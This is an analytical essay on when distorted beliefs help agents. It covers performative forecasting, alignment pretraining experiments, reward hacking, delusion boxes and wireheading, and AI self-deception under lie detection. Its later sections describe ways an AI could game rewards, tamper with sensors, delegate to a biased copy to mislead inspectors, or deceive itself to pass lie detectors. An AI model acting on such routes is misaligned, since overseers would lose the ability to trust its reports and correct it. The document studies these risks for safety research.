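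If Emily believes what she sees, x is 1 and each of the ten children has an even chance of coming out. Her best credence about each is 0.5, with an expected squared error of 0.25, so her total error is

0 + (10 × 0.25) = 2.5.

If she could become certain that there is no child in front of her, she would be completely wrong about that. But all ten would then be sure to come out, and she could predict this perfectly. Her total error would be

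1 + (10 × 0) = 1.

One absurd belief would make her more accurate overall. Greaves argued that if people should maximise accuracy, then she should hold this belief, even though it is plainly irrational.

Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, answer that we should judge a belief by how well it fits the world, not by the results of adopting it. They use the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when his list says butter, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective writes down butter, the mistake is in the record. Beliefs are like the detective's record. If Emily wants only accuracy, denying that she can see a child is an effective way to get it, but the resulting belief would still be irrational.

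This is convincing and resembles Parfit's point that a benefit from holding a belief isn't evidence for it. The extra accuracy is a kind of bribe, though Emily gets true beliefs instead of money. By Konek and Levinstein's standard, the climber's certainty that he will succeed is also irrational, because his chance is 80 per cent, even though that certainty may save his life. Credences of 0.1 and 0.9 both meet the standard if they are fixed points, so it doesn't decide between them.

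### Retraining on data that a model has changed

Developers often retrain a machine-learning model on data collected after they deploy it. If the model affects people's behaviour, it also affects that data. For example, loan applicants may change what they report once a bank changes how it assesses them. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced a general theory of this process in *Performative Prediction* (2020).

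In their framework, θ stands for the model's settings and D(θ) for the data that result from deploying it. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on a piece of data z. A stable model θₛ has the lowest expected loss on the data that it produces:

E[ℓ(z; θₛ)] ≤ E[ℓ(z; θ)] for every θ, with z drawn from D(θₛ) on both sides.

An optimal model θₒ has the lowest loss when each model is tested on the data it would itself produce:

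E[ℓ(z; θₒ)], with z from D(θₒ), ≤ E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z from D(θ), for every θ.

Retraining a stable model on data collected while it is in use returns the same model, so a developer who looks only at those data will see no reason to change it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber. A different model might still have a lower loss once people had reacted to it.

They distinguish two ways of reducing loss: learning, which means fitting the present data better, and steering, which means changing the data so that they are easier to predict. Suppose that an event's true chance is 0.2 + 0.6p when the forecast is p, and a forecaster moves from 0.5 to 1. If the event still had a 50 per cent chance, the expected squared error would rise from 0.25 to 0.50. But the new forecast raises the event's chance to 80 per cent, so steering reduces the error to 0.20.

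Perdomo and colleagues also proved a condition under which retraining converges to a stable model. It uses three quantities:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data, or the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model.
- β is the most that the slope of the loss can change for each unit of change in the data.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly the slope changes as the settings change.

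If ε is less than γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and repeated retraining approaches it. After k rounds, the remaining distance is at most

(εβ/γ)ᵏ × the starting distance.

For a single forecast judged by squared error, β and γ are both 2, so retraining converges if the slope of f is always between −1 and 1. When f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, the fixed point is 0.5, and each round shrinks the gap between the forecast and the fixed point to 60 per cent of its previous size. A forecaster who starts at 0.9 is about 0.0024 away from the fixed point after ten rounds. In the self-defeating case, the slope is exactly −1, so the gap never shrinks.

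According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), this guarantee no longer holds if any of the theorem's assumptions fails. Later work has looked for methods that need weaker assumptions. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) train on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest. They prove that this method converges for a broader class of problems, and it also converged faster in their experiments. The self-defeating case shows why using old data can help. If the forecaster predicts the average of all the frequencies seen so far, the forecasts go from 0.9 to 0.1 to 0.5 and stay there. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reports related results for language models.

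Using all the past data also helps when no accurate forecast exists. If an event happens exactly when its forecast is 0.5 or less, a forecaster who starts at 0.9 and then predicts the fraction of times it has happened so far will next forecast 0, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.57 and so on. The event happens about half the time. Over a long record, repeating any single forecast would not have done noticeably better on the same outcomes.

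Farina and Perdomo prove that this works in general. If a learning method's average error approaches that of the best single model in hindsight, then a random choice among all the models it has produced is approximately stable, however people respond to predictions. This also avoids having to find one stable model, which recent research has shown can be extremely hard to compute when predictions have a strong influence. But stability guarantees little here, since anyone who saw a forecast of exactly 0.5 in the example could be certain that the event would happen.

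Perdomo (2025) returns to Morgenstern's question in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen 70 per cent of the time when the forecast is 70 per cent, and likewise for other forecasts. Perdomo proves that an algorithm can efficiently find approximately calibrated predictions, even if the response to them has jumps, as long as the predictions affect only outcomes and not the other facts about each person. But such predictions can be nearly useless, because they may explain none of the variation in outcomes. In the first example in this section, which is an extreme case, the true chance is 0.2 + 0.6p for a forecast of p, and the accurate forecast of 0.5 has a higher expected error than any other.

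### Rewarding inaccurate forecasts

This creates a problem for anyone who pays for forecasts or trains an AI system to make them. A proper scoring rule is supposed to give forecasters their best expected score when they report their true credence. Squared error is one such rule, if lower errors earn higher rewards. But proper scoring rules normally assume that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in a 1956 paper.

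The expected squared error of a forecast has two parts:

f(p)[1 − f(p)] + [p − f(p)]².

The first part measures how uncertain the event is, and the second measures how far the forecast is from the true chance. If the forecast doesn't influence the event, the forecaster can reduce only the second part and does best by being accurate. A forecaster with influence can also reduce the first part by making the event more predictable.

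| Forecast | True chance | Error from uncertainty | Error from inaccuracy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.2275 | 0.01 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.2275 | 0.01 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The forecaster does best by claiming to be certain of an outcome, whatever that outcome is. In the bank-run example, the best forecast is that a run is certain. This forecast makes the chance of a run 94.6 per cent, so its expected squared error is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an accurate forecast of 10 per cent. A newspaper that trained its AI system to minimise squared error could therefore be training it to cause bank runs, even though the reward depends only on forecast error.

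Oesterheld and colleagues studied this problem because some researchers have proposed making AI systems safer by limiting them to answering questions or making forecasts, as so-called oracles. They prove that for any strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases with only one accurate forecast in which an inaccurate forecast gets a better expected score. Under fairly mild assumptions, a forecast between 0 and 1 that gets the best expected score is almost never accurate.

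How inaccurate the best-scoring forecast is depends on how much the forecast influences the outcome. Let f(p) be the true chance when the forecast is p. With squared error and two outcomes, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the true chance is at most the steepest slope of f multiplied by the forecast's distance from 0.5. For example, if f(p) = 0.56 + 0.2p, the accurate forecast is 0.70, but the best-scoring forecast is about 0.77, which makes the true chance about 0.71. In 948 simulated examples with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecasts and the true probabilities was 0.10.

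A forecaster who reports a chance of 1 while believing it is 0.8 has an accurate belief but makes a dishonest report. If an AI system has no estimate apart from its forecast, though, the forecast is in effect a distorted belief. As with an optimism bonus, the difference matters if someone wants to use the estimate for another purpose.

One remedy is to change the scoring rule. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when an event either happens or doesn't, and the forecast's influence has a known limit, some scoring rule makes the best forecast as close to accurate as the designer likes. But such rules are impractical. If the slope of f is at most 0.6 and the designer wants forecasts to be within one percentage point of the true chance, the rule they construct makes a small mistake near two-thirds matter more than 1,000 times as much as the same mistake near one-half. Every rule that achieves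 this accuracy has a similar imbalance. If there are more than two outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee such accuracy.

In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) adds audits to the forecasting model and describes a simple class of scoring rules that removes the incentive to manipulate events.

Another approach is to treat the outcome as fixed when choosing the forecast. In each round, training rewards the system for matching the chance that resulted from the last forecast, so the system has no incentive to choose a forecast for its influence. Repeated retraining works this way and leads to an accurate forecast if it converges. Prediction markets can come close to this if each trader is too small to affect the price much. But these methods don't choose the best fixed point. In the bank-run example, a forecast that starts at 0.7 will end up at 0.9.

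A forecaster could also predict what would happen if nobody read the forecast. Publishing the forecast wouldn't affect the outcome it describes, but readers wouldn't learn what will happen once they know the forecast. "Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules" instead proposes conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an event under a stated condition. For example, a forecaster might say that a bank run has a 5 per cent chance if the government guarantees deposits and a 60 per cent chance if it doesn't. Both figures can be right even if publishing them persuades the government to act, as long as the forecast doesn't influence depositors in any other way. Oesterheld and colleagues also point to earlier research showing that forecasters may misreport such probabilities to influence the decision.

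Even with these remedies, someone must decide which accurate forecast would be best. A newspaper that could truthfully publish either 0.1 or 0.9 has a good reason to publish 0.1, but it needs a goal besides accuracy to recognize that reason. A forecaster with other goals may also be tempted to mislead people.

### Predictions that AI will misbehave

Language models may fulfil predictions that people make about them. The models first learn to predict text, including a great deal of fiction, news and research about AI systems that deceive or disobey people. Developers then prompt them to act as an AI assistant. If a model acts the way its training text portrays AI systems, warnings about bad behaviour could help cause that behaviour. This idea is called self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what an AI system's developers intend.

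When someone asks a model that has learned only to predict text to play an AI assistant, the model acts by predicting what the assistant would do. If it gives a probability of p to the assistant misbehaving, its actual chance of misbehaving is also p. Every value of p is therefore a fixed point, and the training text determines which one the model learns.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and learned from about 550 billion tokens (pieces of text). The first model learned from ordinary text, and the second from text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of artificial documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. The systems behaved badly in one model's documents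 and well in the other's.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a choice between an acceptable action and a misaligned one. In one question, a model had to choose whether to make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, to see whether any effect would carry over to new situations.

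| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations in the documents | Misaligned choices, new situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| With added stories of bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| With added stories of good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large benefit, which carried over to new situations. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. The bad examples raised the rate of misaligned choices by only 6 percentage points in familiar situations and not at all in new ones. A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so a rate of 51 per cent may partly reflect the lack of a clear tendency. The filtered model provides better evidence that ordinary writing about AI makes models more misaligned. But the filter removed about 9 per cent of the documents in the main training stage, including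 general discussion of AI as well as negative portrayals.

Besides predicting how AI would behave, the artificial documents described systems choosing an action and explained why those systems rejected the alternative. The models could therefore have been copying examples of good reasoning rather than fulfilling a prophecy about AI. Comparing the effects of these documents with those of bare predictions, such as "AI systems will be trustworthy", would help distinguish the two explanations.

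Commercial language models are trained further to make them helpful and safe. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same version of this training, and some of the differences remained. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, and the one with good examples did so 9 per cent of the time. But the model with bad examples now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove, in which case a prediction of misbehaviour could help prevent it.

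The good examples didn't have to be present from the start. Models trained on them only in the last 1 per cent of initial training made misaligned choices 15.2 per cent of the time after safety training, compared with 13.2 per cent for models trained on them throughout. The models with good examples scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average in tests of general ability.

These models were far smaller than leading commercial systems, and the researchers trained only one of each kind, so chance differences between training runs could have affected the results. The models were also tested on choosing between two written options, not on carrying out a task. Tice and colleagues found that good examples didn't prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to do one narrow bad thing begins to misbehave more generally.

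Other researchers have had more success against emergent misalignment by changing what a model learns about the meaning of its behaviour. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic on reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting flaws in a test. Models that learned to do this also became misaligned in other ways, but this wider misalignment disappeared when the researchers trained the models on documents that broke the association between reward hacking and being a bad AI system. The models' other bad behaviour thus seems to have depended partly on what their training text implied about systems that cheat.

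If stories about well-behaved AI make a model behave well, the model doesn't need a false belief about itself. The stories were fictional, but the model's behaviour makes their description of AI roughly true. The description may not be completely true, since the model with the good examples still chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time. Someone who judged the model's safety by the stories would be slightly too optimistic.

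## When a capable AI system would prefer a distorted world model

The models that Tice and colleagues trained could not choose what they learned about AI. A more capable system might choose what to find out, edit its own memory or train its successor, so it could in principle give itself a distorted world model. Developers could also distort a system's world model by accident, if their training rewarded behaviour that a false belief made easier. Whether a distortion is worth having depends on how much the system would lose by being wrong and whether it could get the same gain another way.

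### Why most goals favour accuracy

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to become more rational whatever their goals, unless their designers took steps to prevent it. Part of the argument is that others can exploit an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and also 0.6 that it won't. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and another 60 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. It spends $1.20 and gets a dollar back, so it loses 20 cents whether or not it rains.

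*AI prediction case study 5* reviews Omohundro's argument and objects that the theorem behind the argument doesn't directly imply that an AI system will be driven to become rational. Bostrom (2012) similarly argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent who never meets a clever bookmaker loses little by having inconsistent credences and saves the effort of correcting them.

Bostrom argues that better predictions and plans make an agent more likely to achieve almost any final goal, so agents that want very different things have the same reason to seek knowledge. A system that only wanted to calculate the digits of pi would still need to understand computers, power supplies and the people who might switch it off.

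Bostrom allows several exceptions. Knowledge may take too much time or storage. An agent may value ignorance of something for its own sake, or other people may want it to be ignorant. It may also gain from a commitment, or from the impression that its beliefs make on others. Bostrom notes that the standard proof that information never has negative value assumes that agents can't inspect each other's internal workings. This assumption fails in games where biases are useful.

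One of Bostrom's examples is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and digests part of its own brain. The larva loses abilities it no longer needs, but it doesn't acquire false beliefs. A comment on *AI prediction case study 5* discusses another apparent exception, an agent that gives up some rationality for pleasure. If the agent ultimately wants pleasure, this is an ordinary trade, like spending money on a holiday.

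These exceptions may matter less as a system becomes more powerful. Bostrom argues that an agent with very ambitious goals would value cognitive improvement especially highly if it had a chance of becoming the first superintelligence. An agent without serious rivals would also have no use for a belief that worked by frightening or reassuring them.

### What the theorems prove

Bostrom's argument shows that accuracy is useful. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent needs an accurate world model. The paper considers an agent that can achieve many different goals, each of which may require a long sequence of steps. It proves that anyone who can see which actions the agent chooses for which goals can work out how its environment behaves.

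Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a door 35 per cent of the time. An experimenter offers it two goals. If the robot moves left first, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times in 20 presses. If it moves right first, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. When k is 6, the door has a 42 per cent chance of opening at most k times, so the robot does better to move right. When k is 7, that chance rises to 60 per cent, so the robot does better to move left. From the switch at 7 out of 20, the experimenter can infer that the door opens about 35 per cent of the time, even if nothing in the robot's design looks like a model of a door.

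An agent that makes mistakes may switch a little too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise. Let p be the true probability that an action has a certain result, and p̂ the estimate. Let n be the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and δ its failure rate, so that it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Then

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / [(n − 1)(1 − δ)]).

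If p is 0.5, n is 101 and δ is 0.2, the estimate is within about 0.08 of the truth. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as possible (δ = 0.9) must have an accurate model if its goals are long enough. When n is 10,001, for example, the estimate is within about 0.02 of the truth.

The theorem constrains beliefs about rare events much less, which leaves the most room for distortion there. If p is 0.001, n is 101 and the agent never makes a mistake, the limit is about 0.0045, more than four times p. An agent could therefore treat a one-in-a-thousand disaster as impossible and still meet the theorem's standard of competence.

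The theorem also doesn't apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can choose perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. Their main proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions for agents with a failure rate below one-half. But Cifuentes notes that an agent with goals about what it observes, rather than what is really there, can be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

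Richens and Everitt (2024) prove an earlier theorem, about causal knowledge, in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a certain treatment. On the old ward, the doctor could rely on two symptoms usually occurring together. On the new one, the doctor has to know whether one symptom causes the other, because treating the cause will remove both and treating the effect will not. They prove that an agent that makes good decisions after a wide enough range of such changes must have learned an approximately correct causal model. If the agent's decisions are optimal, the model is exact.

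This theorem requires the agent to cope with changes to every relevant part of its environment, and it covers only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't affect that environment, such as diagnosis. Richens and Everitt expect that the second restriction can be removed, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, judging by its title, removes it.

Neither theorem rules out every useful distortion. Richens and colleagues say they have shown only that the agent's policy contains a model, not how the agent uses it or what the agent knows. An agent with exaggerated fears and a high threshold for acting on them might behave exactly like one with accurate credences. However, the agent that multiplied its odds of fire by 100 fled the building at the right time but was also ready to jump out of a window. An agent with thousands of goals would need a separate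 correction for each, so storing the accurate figure would be simpler.

A larger gap is that the environment in the 2025 theorem follows fixed rules and doesn't react to what the agent believes. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the robber who leaves because the father is mad, or the firm that cuts its output because its rival is too optimistic. The agent's goals in the theorem are also about events in the world, so it doesn't apply to an agent that values a belief for its own sake.

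### Four conditions

A capable agent, or whoever shapes it, would have reason to prefer a distorted belief only under four conditions:

1. The gain comes from something other than the agent's own better choices, or the distortion makes up for a limit on how the agent can choose. Otherwise an agent with accurate credences could make the same choices.
2. No substitute with true beliefs works as well, once the cost of each is taken into account.
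3. The error can be contained, so that it doesn't do more harm in other decisions than it does good in the one it is for.
4. The agent, its training or its designer is able to select the distortion.

The two-firm game shows why containment matters. A firm that visibly believed buyers would pay up to 15, when their true limit was 12, earned 18 instead of 16. Suppose the firm is then offered the right to be the only seller in a second, identical market for 45. With accurate beliefs, it would refuse, because it could earn at most 36 there. The optimistic firm accepts because it expects to earn 56.25. It makes 7.5 units and sells them at 4.5 each for 33.75, so it loses 11.25, more than five times the 2 it gained from its false belief in the first market.

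A general-purpose AI system uses its world model for far more decisions than a textbook firm does, so an error is harder to contain. It could keep the false belief in a separate part of its memory and ignore it elsewhere, but it would then need to know where the belief was false.

Software can select a distortion more easily than people can. A system that could edit its memory might write in a false belief and erase the record of doing so. Training can produce a distortion without any such plan, because it strengthens whatever earns a higher score, whether or not anyone understands why. A designer can also introduce one by choosing what goes into the training data, though it may serve the designer and not the system.

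| Mechanism | Where the gain comes from | Substitute with true beliefs | When a distortion might still be better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | The threatener gives up | A provable policy of refusing | Others can see the belief but can't verify the policy |
| Visible bias in games | Rivals give way | A binding commitment to the same act | The agent has no way to bind itself |
| Ignorance in games | Rivals react to what the agent knows | Ignorance itself, which needs no false belief | Others would suspect the agent of looking |
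| Persuasion | Listeners trust sincerity | Facts that listeners can check | Listeners can detect lies but can't check the facts |
| Pleasant beliefs | The agent values the belief | Enjoying a hope without planning around it | The agent's final goal is to hold the belief |
| Self-control | A later self acts differently | A penalty or a restriction on later choices | The later self could undo any restriction |
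| Unequal costs of error and limited capacity | The belief makes up for a bad rule or too little memory | A better threshold or a simpler accurate summary | Changing the rule would cost more than changing the belief |
| Learning algorithms | The agent explores more, or takes fewer risks | A bonus or penalty stored separately | The system can't measure or store the two separately |
| Self-fulfilling beliefs | The belief changes the outcome | An accurate belief at a better fixed point | No good fixed point exists and performance depends on confidence |

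Greater capability weakens several of these cases. A system with more memory has less need for a crude model, and one that can estimate the value of information has less need for an optimism bonus. Self-control should also be less of a problem. Bostrom argues that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its later self still has them. The remaining cases are mostly those where others respond to the agent's beliefs, or where the agent's goals refer to its own beliefs or observations.

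### Substitutes for software agents

Bostrom describes an agent that misses out on good deals because nobody trusts it to keep its word. The agent could make keeping its commitments a final goal and let others verify the change. This resembles Gauthier's trustworthy farmer, except that here the neighbour could inspect the farmer's mind. The agent changes its goals while keeping an accurate world model.

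Programs that can read each other's code can also cooperate without changing their goals. Suppose two programs play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each program's owner could submit a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both owners do this, both programs get 3. If one owner switched to any other program, the other program would defect, and the owner who switched would get at most 1. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium.

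A false belief about the other player couldn't have achieved this, but the rule is fragile because two programs that differ by a single comma will defect against each other. Practical versions would have to recognise programs that behave alike even when their code differs. Reading code also doesn't settle who gets the better deal, since two programs could each contain a readable commitment to demand 99 points out of 100.

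Current AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read like ordinary code. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith discusses a scenario by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in which one system wants to make paperclips and another staples. The staple-maker writes a promise to share power into its own code, and the paperclip-maker checks it. Carlsmith replies that if both were neural networks, the staple-maker would need to be able to rewrite its own numbers in the right way, and the paperclip-maker to interpret them. If the two were conspiring against people, they would probably also have to hide these abilities. Carlsmith considers these strong assumptions for systems only somewhat more capable than humans.

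If a rival can't verify a commitment by inspecting a system's neural network, it might not be able to find a false belief there either. A false belief would have the advantage over a commitment only if beliefs turned out to be easier to read, or if rivals judged the system by its past behaviour and a false belief was the easiest way to keep that behaviour consistent.

Some substitutes reduce the harm from threats instead of preventing them. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an agent adopts so that threats will target that goal instead of something that matters. Suppose an AI system protects a hospital's patient records, and a blackmailer threatens to delete them. The system could start treating a file of random digits as equally valuable, while knowing that the file is useless to the hospital. If the file is slightly easier to delete than the records, the blackmailer will threaten the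 file instead, and carrying out the threat won't harm the patients.

For this to work, the system has to respond to threats against the digits exactly as it would have responded to threats against the records. If it gives in more readily, it will attract more blackmailers, and if it gives in less readily, they will go back to threatening the records. It also has to convince them that it treats the file this way.

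Safe Pareto improvements apply the same idea to both sides of a conflict. Suppose two owners let AI systems negotiate for them, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the systems will make incompatible demands and start a fight in which each owner would lose 50. The owners could agree to replace the fight with a contest in which each loses only 5, and instruct the systems to negotiate as if the loss were still 50. Each owner's expected loss falls from 10 to 1. The change is safe because it leaves neither owner worse off, whatever the systems would have done before, so the owners don't have to estimate how likely a fight is or who would win the negotiation.

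The instruction to negotiate as before is essential because, if the systems took advantage of the milder penalty, they would make tougher demands and clash more often. The owners could prevent this by deceiving the systems into thinking the fight was still real. But if the systems reliably follow instructions, they can know the truth and behave the same way.

Delegation is the closest substitute for a false belief. Kolumbus and Nisan found that the owner of a learning program could profit by telling it the wrong costs while remembering the right ones. An AI system might do this with a copy of itself. Bostrom suggests that advanced software agents could easily make exact duplicates and exchange memories and skills. For example, the column player in Osborne's game could look at the state and send a copy that hadn't seen it to play for her. She could then use the information for other purposes,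 and the row player would still choose Bottom, provided he could be sure she wasn't passing it to the copy.

A system that delegates a task to a biased or uninformed copy of itself confines the error to that copy, since the original keeps its accurate model and can delete the copy afterwards. This separation could also mislead anyone who oversees the system. An inspector who questions only the copy will get honest answers that are false or incomplete, like a customer who asks a car dealer's sales staff about a fault they haven't been told about.

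### Reward that depends on perceived success

Sometimes an agent's score depends on how things appear to it. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), study this with an imaginary device they call a delusion box. Everything the agent observes passes through the box, and the agent can program the box to change it. At first the box leaves the observations alone. They ask which of four idealised agents would use it:

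- A reward-seeking agent wants a high reward signal, which is part of what it observes. It programs the box to show the maximum reward at all times.
- A goal-seeking agent wants its observations to show that it has reached a goal. It also uses the box, because faking the right observations is usually quicker than reaching the goal.
- A prediction-seeking agent wants to predict its next observation correctly. It makes the box produce a simple sequence that it can always predict.
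- A knowledge-seeking agent wants to rule out as many theories about its environment as it can. It avoids relying on the box, because observations it has written itself teach it nothing.

The first three agents don't have to be certain that the box exists before they use it. Suppose the reward-seeking agent can get an average reward of 0.5 out of a maximum of 1 without the box. Ring and Orseau show that it will use the box once its credence that the box exists is above 1/(2 − 0.5), or two-thirds, if not before. The goal-seeking agent may need a far lower credence, because in their model the value of reaching the goal halves with each step of delay. If faking success takes one step and real success takes 11, a credence of about one in a thousand is enough.

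None of this requires a false belief. The reward-seeking agent needs an accurate world model to find the box and program it. It then receives a false reward signal, but it knows why the signal is high, and Ring and Orseau point out that it can still receive other information about the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their own observations, so they blind themselves to the world. Even this is closer to chosen ignorance than to false belief, since an agent that remembers programming the box has no reason to believe what the box shows.

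The reward-seeking agent, too, may still need accurate information. In a second version of the model, the environment can alter the agent's code. Once the agent is receiving the maximum reward, the only remaining threat is that something might change it or switch it off. Ring and Orseau argue that under reasonable conditions it will behave just like an agent whose only goal is to survive. Such an agent would be deluded only about its reward, if at all, and would have strong reasons to understand the people around it.

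Whether an agent falsifies its observations, its beliefs or neither depends on what it is trying to maximise. Suppose a robot has a 90 per cent chance of cleaning a room. It could instead rig its sensor to always report a clean room, or edit its memory to make itself certain that the room is clean. The table shows the expected score of each plan, assuming that the robot would remember rigging the sensor but not editing its memory.

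| What the robot maximises | Clean the room | Fix the sensor | Edit its memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the room is clean | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| What the sensor reports | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Its own later credence that the room is clean | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

Only a robot that maximises its own later credence would prefer a false belief, much like a person who holds a belief because it is pleasant. A robot that cares about the room is like the mother who wants her child to be healthy.

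*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends designs like the one in the table's first row, in which the agent calculates utility from its model of the environment instead of from its raw observations. When such an agent considers tampering with the sensor, its present model predicts that the room will still be dirty, so the plan scores badly. This safeguard depends on the model being accurate. In the paper's example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. The agent must also judge future outcomes by its present model. If it used its later model instead, it would have the same incentive as the robot that edits its memory.

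Developers can't yet write a goal like "the room is clean" directly into a large neural network. Instead, they reward a system when they think it has succeeded, and the system may learn to pursue a clean room, a report that the room is clean, or the reward itself. A system that learned to pursue the report would have a reason to mislead its developers, but it could do so with an accurate model of the room.

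### Self-deception under inspection

Researchers are trying to build lie detectors that compare what an AI system says with what it internally represents as true. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that even a perfect detector would miss a system that sincerely believes a dangerous plan is safe. If asked whether it is working for people's good, the system could honestly say yes, and its overseers probably wouldn't stop it. Hendrycks extends Trivers's hypothesis to AI, suggesting that if developers and customers reject systems that lie, systems that appear benevolent and believe they are benevolent may spread.

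The better others are at detecting lies, the more a speaker gains by believing a falsehood instead of lying. The car seller gained only 8 percentage points by believing his own story because people are so bad at spotting lies. AI systems might face much better detectors, and one that was right 95 per cent of the time about both liars and honest speakers would raise the gain to 90 points.

A system with good intentions would also satisfy the lie detector by telling the truth about them, so training will favour self-deception only if something else rewards bad behaviour. Suppose a system earns 10 points for doing a task properly and 12 for cutting corners in a way that the graders don't notice. It then has to say whether it cut corners, and it loses 5 points if the detector flags its answer as a lie. The detector is right 95 per cent of the time.

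| System | Expected score | Expected score if graders also catch half of all cut corners and deduct 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task properly and says so | 9.75 | 9.75 |
| Cuts corners and lies about it | 7.25 | 4.25 |
| Cuts corners but believes it did the task properly | 11.75 | 8.75 |

When the detector is the only check, the self-deceived system is the most successful. The honest system does best once graders catch enough of the cut corners. Checking what systems do therefore removes much of the reward for self-deception, although such checking may be impossible when people can't judge the work.

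Selection can have a similar effect without any lying or detecting. Suppose a company tries ten AI advisers. All are honest and have no motive to please it, but they make random errors. If the company keeps the one that finds the least fault with its plans, that adviser will probably be too favourable, for the same reason that the highest of ten noisy measurements is usually too high.

Carlsmith thinks that pressure towards self-deception could well occur, and recommends keeping lie detectors for testing instead of using them in training. But he doubts that self-deception much changes the worst danger, which is scheming, where a system behaves well during training so that it, or other AI systems, can gain power later. A system that has deceived itself so thoroughly that it no longer looks for opportunities to take power isn't scheming, because a schemer must contain some process that recognises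 such opportunities and acts on them. If a system does contain such a process, it makes little difference whether it is lying or mistaken about its motives, except that some lie detectors might miss a system that is mistaken.

This seems right about scheming. A hidden aim can guide a long, complicated plan only if some part of the system has accurate information about the aim and the chances of achieving it. Von Hippel and Trivers's theory requires a divided mind for the same reason. But a self-deceived system could be dangerous without a plan. It might sincerely promise never to misuse a company's bank account and then do so when it had the chance, just as a person may be wrong about how they would handle a temptation they have never faced. Training rarely corrects such a belief, because the situation may never have come up.

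Carlsmith also considers whether training could lead a system to believe wrongly that its goals will survive training. If behaving well in training doesn't protect a system's goals from change, a system that wrongly thinks it does would try harder to score well, so training might reinforce the mistake. But this error could also reduce the danger somewhat, because a system that schemed to keep wanting paperclips might end up wanting high scores instead. Carlsmith adds that predicting such an error means giving up the usual assumption that advanced systems will have accurate models of the world.

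Other writers question whether human self-deception is the right comparison for AI systems. *Deep deceptiveness* argues that a system may deceive people even if its developers have trained away every thought that looks deceptive. If deceiving people would help the system achieve its goals, that is a fact about the world, and a system good at exploiting useful facts may come to exploit this one through steps that each look innocent. Such a system may have no thought that an inspector would recognise as a lie, and it needn't have any false belief about its motives.

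*Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* suggests that current models often behave dishonestly without any coherent tendency to deceive. Such a tendency may require a system to act as an agent, keep private information over time and succeed in concealing it. If so, a model that forgets each conversation has little to hide from itself, and its false accounts of its own behaviour may be plain errors. Deception and error are hard to tell apart from outside. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports that about a quarter of its labels for examples of deception changed on review.

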